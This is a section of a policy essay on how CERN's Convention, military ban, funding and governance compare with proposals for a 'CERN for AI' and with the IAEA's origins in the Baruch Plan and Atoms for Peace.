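### The working parts of the Convention

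A ban on military work would be weak by itself, because a laboratory can describe almost any research as civil. The Convention reinforces the ban with a closed list of permitted activities. Under the 1953 text, CERN could build and run one laboratory with two accelerators, a proton synchrotron for energies above 10 gigaelectronvolts and a smaller synchro-cyclotron of about 0.6 gigaelectronvolts. It could also organise cooperation in related work such as theoretical physics, cosmic rays and the training of researchers. Any other activity needed the approval of two-thirds of all member states in the Council, where each state has one vote, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

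The list is easier to apply than a statement of purpose, because people can check whether the laboratory is building a reactor without judging a physicist's motives.

A list of machines also goes out of date. Amendments that came into force in January 1971 allowed CERN to have several laboratories, each with "one or more particle accelerators", and let the Council define new programmes within those terms by a two-thirds vote. The amended text of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) keeps the sentence on military work and publication unchanged. Every member has to accept an amendment in writing, and these took just over three years to come into force after the Council recommended them.

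Under Article VI, the director and staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states may not try to influence them. But most researchers at CERN are not on its staff. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), the physicist John Ellis puts the number of external researchers at about 12,000, from more than 100 countries. CERN expects them to respect its peaceful mission, but Ellis concedes that it is difficult to check whether each one does.

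Article III requires members to help people and scientific information move freely for CERN's purposes, but no state has to hand over information if "it considers" that doing so would harm its security. This exception is large, and each state alone judges whether it applies. It covers only members, and CERN has to publish its own results.

The member states interpret all these limits themselves, through the Council. If two members disagree about what the Convention means and the Council cannot settle it, the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice, unless they choose another method. The Council can also expel a member that fails to meet its obligations, by a vote of two-thirds of all members. The Convention gives nobody the job of inspecting CERN for military work or tracking who uses its results.

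### The bombs that members built meanwhile

The Convention restricts only the laboratory, so its member states can do whatever research they like elsewhere. Britain decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, nine months before the Convention was signed. It ratified the Convention in December 1953 and began testing hydrogen bombs in 1957, while helping to pay for CERN's main accelerator.

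The French programme overlapped with CERN even more closely. In December 1954, three months after the Convention came into force, Pierre Mendès France's government approved secret work on a bomb. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, less than three months after CERN's proton synchrotron started up. Francis Perrin, one of the three Frenchmen who signed the 1952 Agreement, was the scientific head of the atomic energy commission that developed the weapon. The commission still keeps its nuclear weapons work in a separate directorate, according to Altmann and colleagues.

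None of this broke the Convention. Britain and France could join CERN partly because its rules did not affect their weapons programmes, and the security exception allowed them not to share findings from those programmes.

The NPT limits what states may do on their own territory, so it needs inspectors. A laboratory's promise about its own work is much easier to obtain but achieves much less. If a CERN for AI adopted Article II of CERN's convention word for word, every member could still build military AI at home. The laboratory might attract some researchers who would otherwise have worked on weapons, but it would not replace an agreement on military AI.

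### Partners and results

CERN applies the military ban mainly when it chooses its partners. Ellis says that CERN has always enforced it strictly, and gives two examples without naming the countries. In one, talks with a research group were going well until the group mentioned its work on military lasers, and the meeting soon ended. In the other, an institute wanted to collaborate, but CERN dropped the idea after finding out that the institute worked on ballistic missiles.

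CERN works with some institutes that also do military research, provided that a fence across the campus separates the military groups from the civilian ones. Only the civilians may collaborate. Ellis's examples show that CERN looks at what a particular group does and does not require its whole institution to be free of military work. But they are anecdotes from a supporter of the rule, so they cannot show how many cases CERN has missed. Cooperation agreements with non-member countries also require those countries to use the results only for non-military purposes.

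CERN requires all its research to be published open access, and it has extended the principle to software and hardware. Its most famous release came in April 1993, when it put the software for the World Wide Web into the public domain. CERN also patents some of its inventions, which lets it charge others for using them. Article II requires CERN to make its results available, but not to let everyone use them for free. Patents are compatible with this duty because they disclose how the inventions work.

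CERN's experiments do not release all their data either. SINP MSU (2025), the nuclear physics institute of Moscow State University, estimates that about 15 per cent of the data available to the Large Hadron Collider experiments are open. Any research group in the world may analyse the open data.

### Russia, Belarus and China

The Moscow institute has a particular reason to be interested in open data. On 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN suspended Russia's observer status. The Council also ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes, according to the CERN Courier. In December 2023 the Council decided to let CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire, ending cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023).

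The decision applied to institutes, not nationalities, so Russians affiliated elsewhere could stay. It was expected to affect about 500 scientists, according to The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted When Europe Lab CERN Cuts Russia* (2024). About 90 found new affiliations in Europe or the United States and could remain at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Around 100 doctoral students had to leave, but kept access to their data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in Russian payments towards the experiments, along with equipment worth 50 million francs.

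The Council gave the invasion as its reason and did not accuse Russian physicists of doing military work at CERN, so this was a political decision by the member states, not an application of Article II. Some supporters of the break, however, objected to the institutes' military links. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of the main experiments, told Physics Today that the debate was about institutes that supported the war and worked on military and "dual-use" projects, which have both civil and military applications.

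The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, remains an exception. It has 16 member countries, but nearly 80 per cent of its budget and 93 per cent of its employees come from Russia. In June 2024 a proposal to end its agreement with CERN failed to win the necessary two-thirds majority. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed the proposal. Borys Grynyov, who leads Ukraine's delegation, says that at least some of the research at Dubna has military uses, a claim that neither he nor CERN could refer to an inspector. CERN's spokesman replied in general terms that all its collaborations are peaceful and that relations with Dubna are now symbolic.

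Existing work with Dubna continues, but the partners may not start new projects, and only scientists who were already involved with CERN may take part. CERN's page for the affected scientists, *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, confirms that the restrictions of March 2022 still apply. Judging by the published summary in CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), the Council made no new decision on Russia or Dubna at its June 2026 meeting.

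Altmann and colleagues oppose the exclusions. They say that CERN had shut out a country's scientists only once before, in 1993, when it excluded Serbia and Montenegro to comply with a binding UN Security Council decision. They also warn that physicists who lose their place in civil research may turn to military work. That is plausible, but they give no figures for how many have.

Meanwhile, CERN renewed its ties with China in November 2026 by signing a new memorandum with a consortium of 25 Chinese universities and institutes, China News Service reported. The consortium works on the four main collider experiments, accelerators and computing. A civil, open laboratory can therefore include military rivals, but its rules do not oblige its members to keep them in. The duty to publish reduces the effect of an exclusion. The Moscow institute expects to use the open data to continue collider research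 without belonging to a CERN collaboration.

### CERN's own rule on AI

CERN now also applies the military ban to artificial intelligence. Its general principles for AI allow the use of AI on its premises "for non-military purposes only". The rule covers staff and anyone else who uses CERN's computing facilities.

The rule governs how people use AI at CERN, but not what else a supplier does with the same product. In its AI strategy for 2026 to 2030, CERN plans to adopt mature products from outside where it can and to develop its own only where its research needs something special. A physicist might therefore analyse collisions with a commercial model that a defence ministry also uses. CERN also favours publishing software and datasets "while protecting critical assets and data", so it accepts that some things should stay private despite its duty to publish.

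### Civil clauses at universities

Many universities have adopted limits like CERN's. In Germany these limits are called civil clauses, and they commit an institution to research for peaceful purposes only. The first dates from 1946, when the occupying powers banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin, which had worked on the V2 rocket. More than 70 German universities and research institutes now have one, according to Altmann and colleagues, who want to preserve them. Japan's national science council made a similar pledge in 1950 and repeated it in 1967 and 2017.

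These clauses have proved easy to weaken. In 2024 the state of Bavaria passed a law that pushes universities to cooperate with the armed forces and bans civil clauses. That year the directors of DESY, a large accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, opened a discussion on whether to allow military research, and staff petitioned against it. In 2015 Japan's defence ministry began to fund university research directly, despite the science council's pledge. Flanders, which had in effect barred public money for military research at civil institutions since the 1990s, relaxed its rules in 2018 to permit research that did not support offensive weapons.

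A university or a regional government can drop such a clause by itself. CERN's members can change Article II only if they all agree in writing, which may be why the sentence has not changed since 1953. If an AI laboratory's civil mission is meant to last, a treaty would protect it better than a mission statement.

Civil clauses also work less well for research with several uses. A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences found them insufficient for dual-use problems, including those in AI. It also thought they might conflict with the constitutional freedom of research. Jürgen Scheffran, who defends the clauses in the same collection as Ellis, accepts that they cannot stop civil research from having military relevance. He argues that they still make military research harder to carry out and strengthen the alternatives.

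### What an AI laboratory could copy

Article VI would be the easiest provision to adopt. Its ban on instructions from "any authority external to the Organization" would cover AI companies as well as governments. The rule was not hard to keep at CERN, because governments had little to gain by pressuring particle physicists. A government would have much more to gain by pressuring someone who knew how a rival's frontier model worked. An AI laboratory would therefore need additional rules, for instance on payments from former employers and on how soon staff could return to them.

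The security exception would encourage states to join an AI laboratory, as it presumably did in 1953, but it would do more damage to the research than it did at CERN. CERN could build an accelerator without Britain's or France's bomb secrets, whereas a laboratory for AI safety would need to know how frontier models behave and fail, the kind of information that governments and companies are most likely to withhold. The laboratory's founders could narrow the exception by listing a few things that members must always share, such as reports of serious AI incidents.

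Article II bars CERN from military work but does not restrict what outsiders do with its published results. This has caused little trouble in particle physics because an army has no obvious use for a measurement of the Higgs boson. An AI laboratory, however, could turn down every military contract and still release a model that an army could use immediately.

A rule permitting only fundamental research would be even harder to apply. When researchers train a large model to study how its abilities develop, the model they study can also write software or look for security flaws.

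Supporters of such limits can reply that a rule can classify activities instead of knowledge. Scheffran recommends finding the points where civil and military development separate and defining them by concrete parameters, as export controls do. The Convention's list of machines took the same approach. An equivalent list for AI might allow a laboratory to develop verification methods, test monitoring tools and study models that others have released. It might forbid the laboratory to train models with more than a set amount of compute, adapt them for armed forces or sell access to them. An auditor could check most of this from contracts and computing records.

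This is a good answer for the laboratory's own conduct. But the compute limit would need frequent revision, and an AI laboratory could not wait three years for each change, as CERN did before 1971. It could follow CERN's later arrangement, in which the treaty fixes the principle and the Council defines the programmes by a two-thirds vote. No list of activities can control what others do with the results, so the laboratory would also have to decide which results to release.

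That decision conflicts with the duty to publish. CERN can publish freely because its findings are of little use to anyone who wants to cause harm. Once a laboratory publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it cannot take them back, and anyone can remove the safeguards by training the model further. A partial solution is to publish findings and safety tools but withhold the weights, much as CERN's experiments publish their results and release only some of the data. This does not work for dangerous methods, because a paper that explains how to get past a model's safeguards gives attackers what they need even if the weights remain secret.

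Secrecy would also weaken the ban on military work. CERN has managed without inspectors partly because it publishes its results and because thousands of visiting scientists, many from rival countries, can see what goes on there. Outsiders would have much less reason to believe that a closed laboratory does only civil work. Members could send their own scientists to observe everything, but each person given access might leak or steal the model weights. The compartmentalised safety laboratory that Ho and colleagues propose would reduce that risk by limiting what each researcher sees, but researchers would then be less likely to notice military work. Such a laboratory would need outside inspectors to make its civil status credible.

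## Paying for and running a shared laboratory

A promise to do only civil research costs a government very little, but accelerators were expensive. CERN's founders asked governments for a small sum to find out what the machines would cost before asking them to pay for the machines themselves. They also did much of the design work before the treaty to build them was in force.

### From proposal to first machine

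The Florence resolution of 1950 gave Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, authority to act but almost no money. Italy, France and Belgium together pledged about $10,000, and Auger opened a small office in early 1951. He chose physicists to serve in a personal capacity and report to him, instead of following the usual practice of having each interested government appoint an official expert. According to Kowarski, he took care to pick people who could present the views held in their own countries. Consultants from eight countries first met in May 1951.

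The consultants suggested building two accelerators. One would be at least as powerful as any in the world. The other, a less powerful machine of a known type, would let Europeans start experiments early and keep the governments working together during the longer project. The consultants also wanted a temporary organisation to do the planning, which they expected to take 12 to 18 months and cost $200,000 to $250,000. As an inducement, every member state would receive all the plans and drawings.

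Government delegates met in Paris in December 1951 with a worked-out agenda. The Agreement of February 1952 would take effect once five states had ratified it, or signed it without conditions, and had together promised at least $100,000. States met these requirements in less than three months, which Kowarski attributes to the small sums involved. West Germany promised $35,000, Italy $25,000 and Norway no more than $5,000. Denmark offered the use of Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen instead of cash.

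The temporary council held its first session in May 1952. Its senior staff worked part-time and lived in seven different countries. One group had to prepare complete plans for the smaller machine, a synchro-cyclotron, so that manufacturers could start work as soon as there was money. Another group had only a proposal to look into "the biggest machine in the world". That summer, physicists at Brookhaven came up with strong focusing, which uses magnets to squeeze the beam alternately in two directions, keeping it narrow enough for much smaller magnets to steer. CERN's planners adopted the idea and raised their target from 10 gigaelectronvolts to between 20 and 30. Nobody had ordered any magnets yet, so the change required only some extra experiments.

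Copenhagen, Arnhem, Geneva and Longjumeau, near Paris, offered sites. The Council chose Geneva in October 1952, and more than 70 per cent of the canton's voters later approved the choice in a referendum. The first seven-year budget, drawn up that autumn, came to 120 million Swiss francs, or $27.3 million. By March 1953 the estimate had risen to 130 million. The Council noted the new figure but did not formally approve it.

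The permanent Convention of July 1953 had much stricter conditions for entering into force than the 1952 Agreement. Seven states, including Switzerland, had to ratify it, and together they had to account for at least 75 per cent of the contributions. Ratification took fifteen months, but CERN moved staff to Geneva without waiting for it and began major excavation in May 1954, four months before the organisation legally existed. If too few parliaments had ratified, CERN would have lost the money it had spent, which came to about 3.7 million francs between May 1952 and September 1954, less than 3 per cent of the planned total.

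CERN's synchro-cyclotron first ran in August 1957, almost eight years after de Broglie's proposal. Its larger machine, the proton synchrotron, first ran in November 1959, almost ten years after the proposal.

Kowarski thinks CERN succeeded partly because it began cheaply, had a sharply defined goal, and involved scientists at every stage of the planning. But beginning cheaply is not enough, since the fusion study group of 1958 also cost little and led to no joint programme.

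### Votes, contributions and ways out

Each member state has one vote in CERN's Council, whatever it pays. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the total and has the same vote as Estonia. Under the amended Convention, the Council sets the scale of contributions every three years, based on each member's average net national income over the three most recent years for which statistics are available. The Council can cap any one state's share and reduce what poorer members pay.

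A large contributor could reasonably worry that small states would vote to spend its money. To limit this risk, the Convention requires that two-thirds of the states voting support a budget, and that two-thirds of all members support a new programme. A state also pays only for the programmes it has joined, and generally votes only on those. To remain a member, it must take part in at least one of CERN's basic programmes, but it can stay out of others.

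Partial membership creates a risk that states will leave halfway through construction. To prevent this, the Council can set a minimum period of participation for a programme and a limit on spending during that period. Any participating state can then veto a change to either. A state that joins late must contribute to the cost of equipment already bought, which reduces the other states' bills. Any state that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote, unless the Council decides that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control.

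Two committees prepare the Council's decisions. Every member country has a representative on the Finance Committee, which examines the budget. The Scientific Policy Committee advises on the research, and its members sit as individual scientists, much as Auger's consultants did. Each country has one scientific and one political delegate on the Council. Hoos and Irgens, who are on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, count this mixture among the main reasons for CERN's success.

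They also credit the treaty with keeping CERN's funding stable over decades. The treaty helps, but members can leave fairly easily. No state could withdraw during the Convention's first seven years. Since then, a member has been able to give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year, subject to any minimum period it has accepted for a particular programme. Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, but most members have stayed because their physicists need CERN's machines.

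By 2025 CERN had 25 member states, which together paid roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. It now wants to build a collider far bigger than the present one, as Feresin (2026) describes in *CERN's next giant leap is a machine that could unlock the universe*. CERN's feasibility study put the cost of the first stage at about 15 billion francs, which is more than twelve years of contributions.

### What people mean by a CERN for AI

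Proposals for a CERN for AI copy different parts of this arrangement, and some copy very little of it. The most detailed is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a European laboratory written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sketches an American-led coalition of countries and companies in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility for all frontier training. The European Commission has launched several programmes that it compares to CERN.

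| Design | Purpose | Members | Cost | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European laboratory | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and a stronger European economy | EU and neighbouring states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Open by default, with a secure tier for sensitive work |
| American-led coalition | AI well beyond human ability, for civilian use | The United States and allies first, eventually every country | No estimate | Secret model weights, but a largely public project |
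| Single facility | All frontier training in one place | Countries that accept rules on compute | At least that of all frontier training | An inspection agency supervises the release of models |
| Commission programmes | European compute and European models | The EU | €50 billion of public money, beside €150 billion pledged by companies | The one frontier model it has chosen to fund will be open source |

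The European laboratory would pool equipment as CERN does, but take most of its organisation from elsewhere. Its research programmes would follow the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives individual directors money and wide freedom for a fixed term. Most programmes would work through universities and companies, while in-house teams would handle anything sensitive. At least a quarter of the laboratory's computing power and staff spending would go to foundational research, such as interpretability. A board of national political representatives would control strategy, with votes weighted partly by how much each country had paid.

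Petropoulos and colleagues reject a treaty because it would take too long. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form for partnerships between public and private bodies, and point out that the one for supercomputers, EuroHPC, was operating ten months after its proposal. But EU auditors found that EuroHPC still had only 36 staff in 2023 and was struggling to recruit specialists. CERN's history also weakens the case against a treaty. Its temporary council began five months after the Paris conference, following about a year of preparation, and did useful work before the permanent treaty took effect. An AI laboratory could also start with a temporary council.

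The plan also replaces CERN's duty to publish with three stages of release. The laboratory would at first publish its models' weights. If later models became too dangerous for that, it would license them to approved firms. It would run the most dangerous ones itself, so that customers could use them without holding a copy. About €25 billion of the budget would go on data centres, an estimate from the think tank's earlier report, *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues.

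**The American-led coalition** that Brundage wants would start with secure chips and data centres, because otherwise somebody would probably steal whatever the partners developed. The partners would next do joint safety research and agree on a plan for building more capable systems. They would combine their compute and methods to build AI well beyond human level only after those steps, and would then share its benefits with the rest of the world. The United States would give early roles to its closest intelligence partners and to countries that are essential to making chips, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Brundage thinks the partners cannot put off the question of Chinese membership for long, and he is unsure what to do about military uses.

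His plan resembles CERN most in how it would begin. One company might contribute 1 per cent of its compute, a second would match it, and the first would then go up to 3 per cent. Companies could also make their promises conditional on enough others joining, as in the 1952 Agreement. The later stages would be much harder than CERN's. CERN's members went from a cheap plan to a machine they all wanted to use, but these companies would have to go from sharing security work to sharing the methods they use to compete, and a company could contribute 1 per cent for years without ever going further.

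Brundage argues that the model weights must stay secret but that most other information about the project should be public, because rivals might mistake a secretive project for an attempt to win the AI race. The partners might also divide up their technical knowledge so that one leaker could not reveal all of it.

**The single facility** needs two institutions. One is a shared laboratory like CERN, but with a monopoly on training frontier models. The other is an inspection agency that would supervise how the models left the laboratory. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to the rules could import large numbers of chips. This gives states without a chip industry a strong reason to sign, but states that can make their own chips have much less reason to. Like the exclusive projects of Miotti and Dewey, the plan depends on inspectors who can find anyone training a frontier model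 elsewhere.

Of the four, only **the Commission's programmes** have substantial money behind them. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €50 billion plan, which *EU to invest €50B to ‘supercharge’ innovation in artificial intelligence* (Science|Business, 2025) linked to her promise of a CERN for AI. The best-known part is a set of "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. According to a Commission plan quoted by AIwire (2025), their inspiration "comes from the ambition that underlies CERN".

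The Commission has also started RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science (European Office of Cyprus, *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’*). In February 2026 the Commission opened a competition to fund one project to train a frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won with a plan for an open-source model of more than 400 billion parameters that would work in all 24 official EU languages (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*). Separately, France, Germany and the Commission planned a non-profit Frontier AI Initiative, which the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* called the best funded of its kind in the world.

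### CERN's budget and timetable against the AI industry's

The 1953 estimate for CERN was about 19 million Swiss francs a year. The proposed European AI laboratory would need €10 billion to €12 billion a year, roughly eight or nine times what CERN's members pay today.

Even that would not put it ahead of the companies. Petropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than 50 times what CERN's members pay in a year. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had just announced a $100 billion venture to build American data centres.

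AI equipment also wears out much faster than CERN's. The proton synchrotron that governments helped pay for when they joined CERN in the 1950s still works, and now feeds protons towards the Large Hadron Collider. AI chips last about four years on average. Replacing €25 billion worth of data centres every four years would cost more than €6 billion a year, excluding researchers' pay. Governments that joined an AI laboratory would therefore have to keep paying to replace its equipment.

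The timetable looks even worse. CERN took five and a half years to get from the 1952 Agreement to its first beam, longer than ChatGPT has existed. Leading AI companies now release new models every few months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to an AI laboratory. CERN had to design its machines and excavate sites for them, whereas anyone with enough money and electricity can buy existing chips. Planning could therefore go much faster. But the research programmes that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would last five to seven years, so a programme chosen today would end several generations of models later. That would be a serious problem for an attempt to build a leading model, but only a minor one for research on a basic question, such as how to interpret a neural network.

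One reply to worries about money is that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few resources, caught up quickly by using new training methods. DeepSeek showed that a poorer newcomer can follow the leaders closely, but not that it can overtake them. Following closely may be enough for safety research, since a laboratory can learn a lot from a model that is six months old.

### Buying what nobody would buy alone

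CERN pooled money for equipment that no member would buy alone and no company wanted. In AI, companies already own the equipment and are rapidly buying more. Even CERN, with its experience of pooling public money for big machines, is working with a private company on AI. In October 2026 it agreed with the French company Mistral to build foundation models for physics, large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks (Reuters, *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics*, 2026).

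After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, the mathematician Koukoulopoulos (2026) urged scientists in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* to quickly develop an institutional response together. Academics lack the equipment they need, much as European physicists did around 1950, so a shared data centre for universities passes the transfer test fairly well. It would help scientists use AI, but it would do little to govern the companies that make it.

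Security is a better candidate for pooling among the companies themselves. Brundage observes that today's AI data centres are either big and insecure or small and secure. Chips can include features that make a model harder to steal, but these are not yet practical for the largest models. Many companies want chip makers such as Nvidia to change that, but each has little bargaining power because demand for chips is so high. This is much closer to CERN's situation, because many companies want the same result and none can easily get it alone.

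Interpretability researchers mostly study either older open models or, if they work at a company, that company's own. Brundage suggests a secure site where outside scientists from around the world could examine the most capable systems without anyone publishing the weights. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one, so such a site could be much cheaper than a laboratory that builds its own. But companies would have to hand over their models. Brundage thinks they might do so to avoid heavier regulation or nationalisation, or for revenue and prestige. Some might, but these are guesses about what companies would want, and CERN never had to test such guesses.

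The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a much cheaper option, an institute of about fourteen resident scholars with $12 million a year, and contrasts it with CERN-for-AI plans that cost billions. Its model is the RAND Corporation, the American research organisation that helped to develop ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability. The scholars would develop concepts for governing AI, not build anything. The institute's annual budget would be close to the total that CERN spent, in today's money, before its Convention came into force. A small institute could therefore be a sensible first stage for governments that do not yet know what kind of laboratory they want.

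### Criticisms and replies

Hoos and Irgens want a CERN for AI and accuse the Commission of "playing with words". In their view, CERN owes its success to a treaty, independence from industry and from any one government, a mix of scientific and political delegates, steady funding, a single site, and researchers who take what they learn back home. They argue that neither gigafactories spread across Europe nor a bundle of research grants follows this model.

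This description is fair. The Commission has adopted CERN's ambition but left out most of its institutional features. If the aim is to give start-ups and universities more computing power, several data centres may serve them better than one campus, and waiting for a treaty would waste time. But the missing features are the important ones if the aim is a research community that governments and companies cannot easily steer. One item on the list is also stricter than CERN's own rules. Hoos and Irgens say that CERN accepts only public funding, but its Convention permits gifts if their conditions are consistent with the organisation's purposes.

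The name can also mislead supporters. In a 2023 course project on the mechanism behind CERN, Wright warned that the comparison with CERN may create a "false sense that we know how" to set up an international organisation for AI. He added that it was often unclear whether the proposals were meant to make AI safer or more capable.

A more serious objection is that a new laboratory would be one more competitor in a race that is already too fast. Petropoulos and colleagues want theirs to be able, one day, to "responsibly push the envelope of AI capabilities". Their plan reserves at least a quarter of resources for foundational research, which leaves up to three-quarters for larger models, applications and hardware. The laboratory would have little influence on how the leaders behaved unless it kept up with them, and then they would have another rival to beat. Petropoulos and colleagues hope instead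 that it would set an example and start a "race to the top" on safety. For that to happen, customers would have to care enough about safety to choose its models over more capable ones. The plan offers only limited evidence that they would, such as a Deloitte finding that organisations that trust AI are 26 per cent more likely to adopt it.

Brundage has a better answer, because his coalition is meant to reduce the number of competitors. A single project with a long lead could slow down when it ran into a safety problem, with little risk that a careless rival would overtake it. This only works if the leading companies join. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave some encouragement in January 2026, when an interviewer at Davos asked whether he would support a pause if all the other big companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, and said he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration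 as human-level AI drew near (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). But he was answering a question that assumed everyone else had already agreed, and getting them to agree is the hard part.

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks oppose a shared AI laboratory because they think it would distract from binding limits. They argue that AI safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, which another research centre would not supply. In their view, governments are likely to fund a European laboratory trying to catch up, which would do little for safety. They think a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would help, but is very unlikely to happen. They want governments to agree on red lines first and then create a body to check compliance.

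Supporters can reply that a shared laboratory and limits on training are compatible. The Future of Life Institute's plan includes both, and a state may find it easier to accept limits on its own training runs if it has a share in a laboratory where that work continues. Governments that pay for gigafactories also want economic growth and independence from American suppliers, and would probably not have spent the same billions on a treaty. The objection does hold against anyone who presents a catch-up laboratory as a safety measure, because such a laboratory restrains nobody.

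The most ambitious designs carry the greatest danger, because a project that held the world's only frontier models would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Brundage accepts that a badly designed project could make matters much worse. He proposes keeping the technology in one place but spreading decisions about it widely. Governments and the public would help set the rules for how the AI behaves, the most important decisions would need approval from many parties, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them. He cites CERN as proof that many countries can jointly control one set of machines.

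CERN is weak evidence that governments would obey the votes of a shared AI laboratory's council. CERN's members respect its Council's votes partly because they would gain little by defying them, or even by seizing the Large Hadron Collider. A government that seized the only superhuman AI might be able to ignore the other members. The country that hosts the data centre would be in the best position to try. Giving larger contributors more votes, as Petropoulos and colleagues propose, would add to the influence of states that are already powerful. An AI laboratory would need physical safeguards as well as voting rules, for example a system that requires several countries to approve before anyone can run or copy a model.

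Brundage also asks how the partners could wind up such a project if it failed. Under CERN's Convention, the host state handles the liquidation, and the members divide what is left in proportion to what they have paid. That works for money and equipment, but model weights cannot be divided, so either every member would leave with a complete copy or the host would keep the only one.

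## Giving states a reason to accept inspection

States join CERN to use its machines, but inspection itself offers them no such benefit. It takes up staff time, may expose commercial secrets and may reveal something a government would rather hide. Governments admit the IAEA's inspectors largely because the countries that had nuclear technology made inspection a condition of sharing it. Those countries settled on this exchange only after the failure of the Baruch Plan, which had offered the Soviet Union much worse terms.

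### The terms of the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee to work out how to bring atomic energy under international control. According to *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), its consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, distrusted any agreement that left nuclear plants in national hands and relied on "police-like methods" of inspection. They wanted an international authority to take over the dangerous activities, which were uranium mining, enrichment and the separation of plutonium, and to leave the rest to states. A national enrichment plant would then be a violation in itself, so anyone who found one would not need to work out what it was for.

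Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He kept most of the consultants' scheme but added punishments for violators, and he insisted that no country should be able to veto them in the Security Council. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages. Once the control system was working, it would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, wanted the opposite order, in which the United States would disarm first and the authority would be set up afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the summer, although the UN commission discussing it lasted until 1952.

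The offer must have looked poor to the Soviet Union, which was behind and would have given up its chance of catching up in return for a promise. It would have had to end the bomb project that Stalin had just sped up, and to let an international body run its mines. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and would have kept them during the transition, and its scientists would have known how to make more if the system collapsed. Even fairer terms might not have saved the plan, since the Soviet project dated from 1943.

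Congress meanwhile tried secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 banned industrial nuclear cooperation with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Soviet Union and Britain still tested their own bombs, and in 1953 Britain began building Calder Hall, the first reactor to deliver electricity in commercial quantities. If the United States wanted to use its civil technology to persuade states to accept inspection, it had to do so before other countries could supply the same technology.

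### Eisenhower's bank

Eisenhower's proposal of December 1953 avoided most of the demands that had defeated the Baruch Plan. It did not require any state to disarm, close a plant or give up its veto. Governments that had uranium and fissionable material, which can sustain a chain reaction, would give some to an international agency. The agency would store and guard it, and pass it on to countries that wanted it for peaceful projects.

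Eisenhower also hoped that these deposits would shrink the stock of material available for bombs. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American negotiators, wrote in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) that this aim tied the agency directly to disarmament. The American government was inconsistent about the aim. In May 1954 it assured the Soviet Union that the proposal was not meant to control atomic weapons, but in 1956 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission told the conference on the agency's statute that he hoped the agency would divert important amounts of material from arsenals.

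The states negotiating the Statute had very different interests. Bechhoefer and Stein sort the future members into three groups. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada already produced fissionable material and would probably never ask the agency for help. A middle group could both give and receive help because its members had uranium, like Belgium and South Africa, or technical skills, like Norway and Sweden. Most countries had neither and would mainly receive help. Eight Western governments, four of them uranium producers, wrote the first draft, which gave most of the power to a Board of Governors on which the suppliers were sure to sit. Countries outside the group objected, and Indonesia's delegate warned against repeating the industrial revolution's division between "haves" and "have-nots". At the final conference the newcomers proposed most of the amendments, and about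 half of those that came to a vote passed.

The suppliers also protected themselves through the rule for bringing the Statute into force, which required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The dates in the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) show that this condition delayed the Statute. Twenty governments had ratified by 19 July 1957, but the Soviet Union was the only one of the five among them. The other four deposited their ratifications on 29 July, and the Statute came into force that day. The rule kept an agency meant to distribute nuclear material from starting work without the countries that had it. An AI agreement could use a similar clause to avoid starting without the countries that make advanced chips or train frontier models.

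### Safeguards as the price of assistance

The IAEA's current Statute still treats inspection as part of a transaction. Article II directs the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. The second objective covers only that assistance, not the recipient's other activities.

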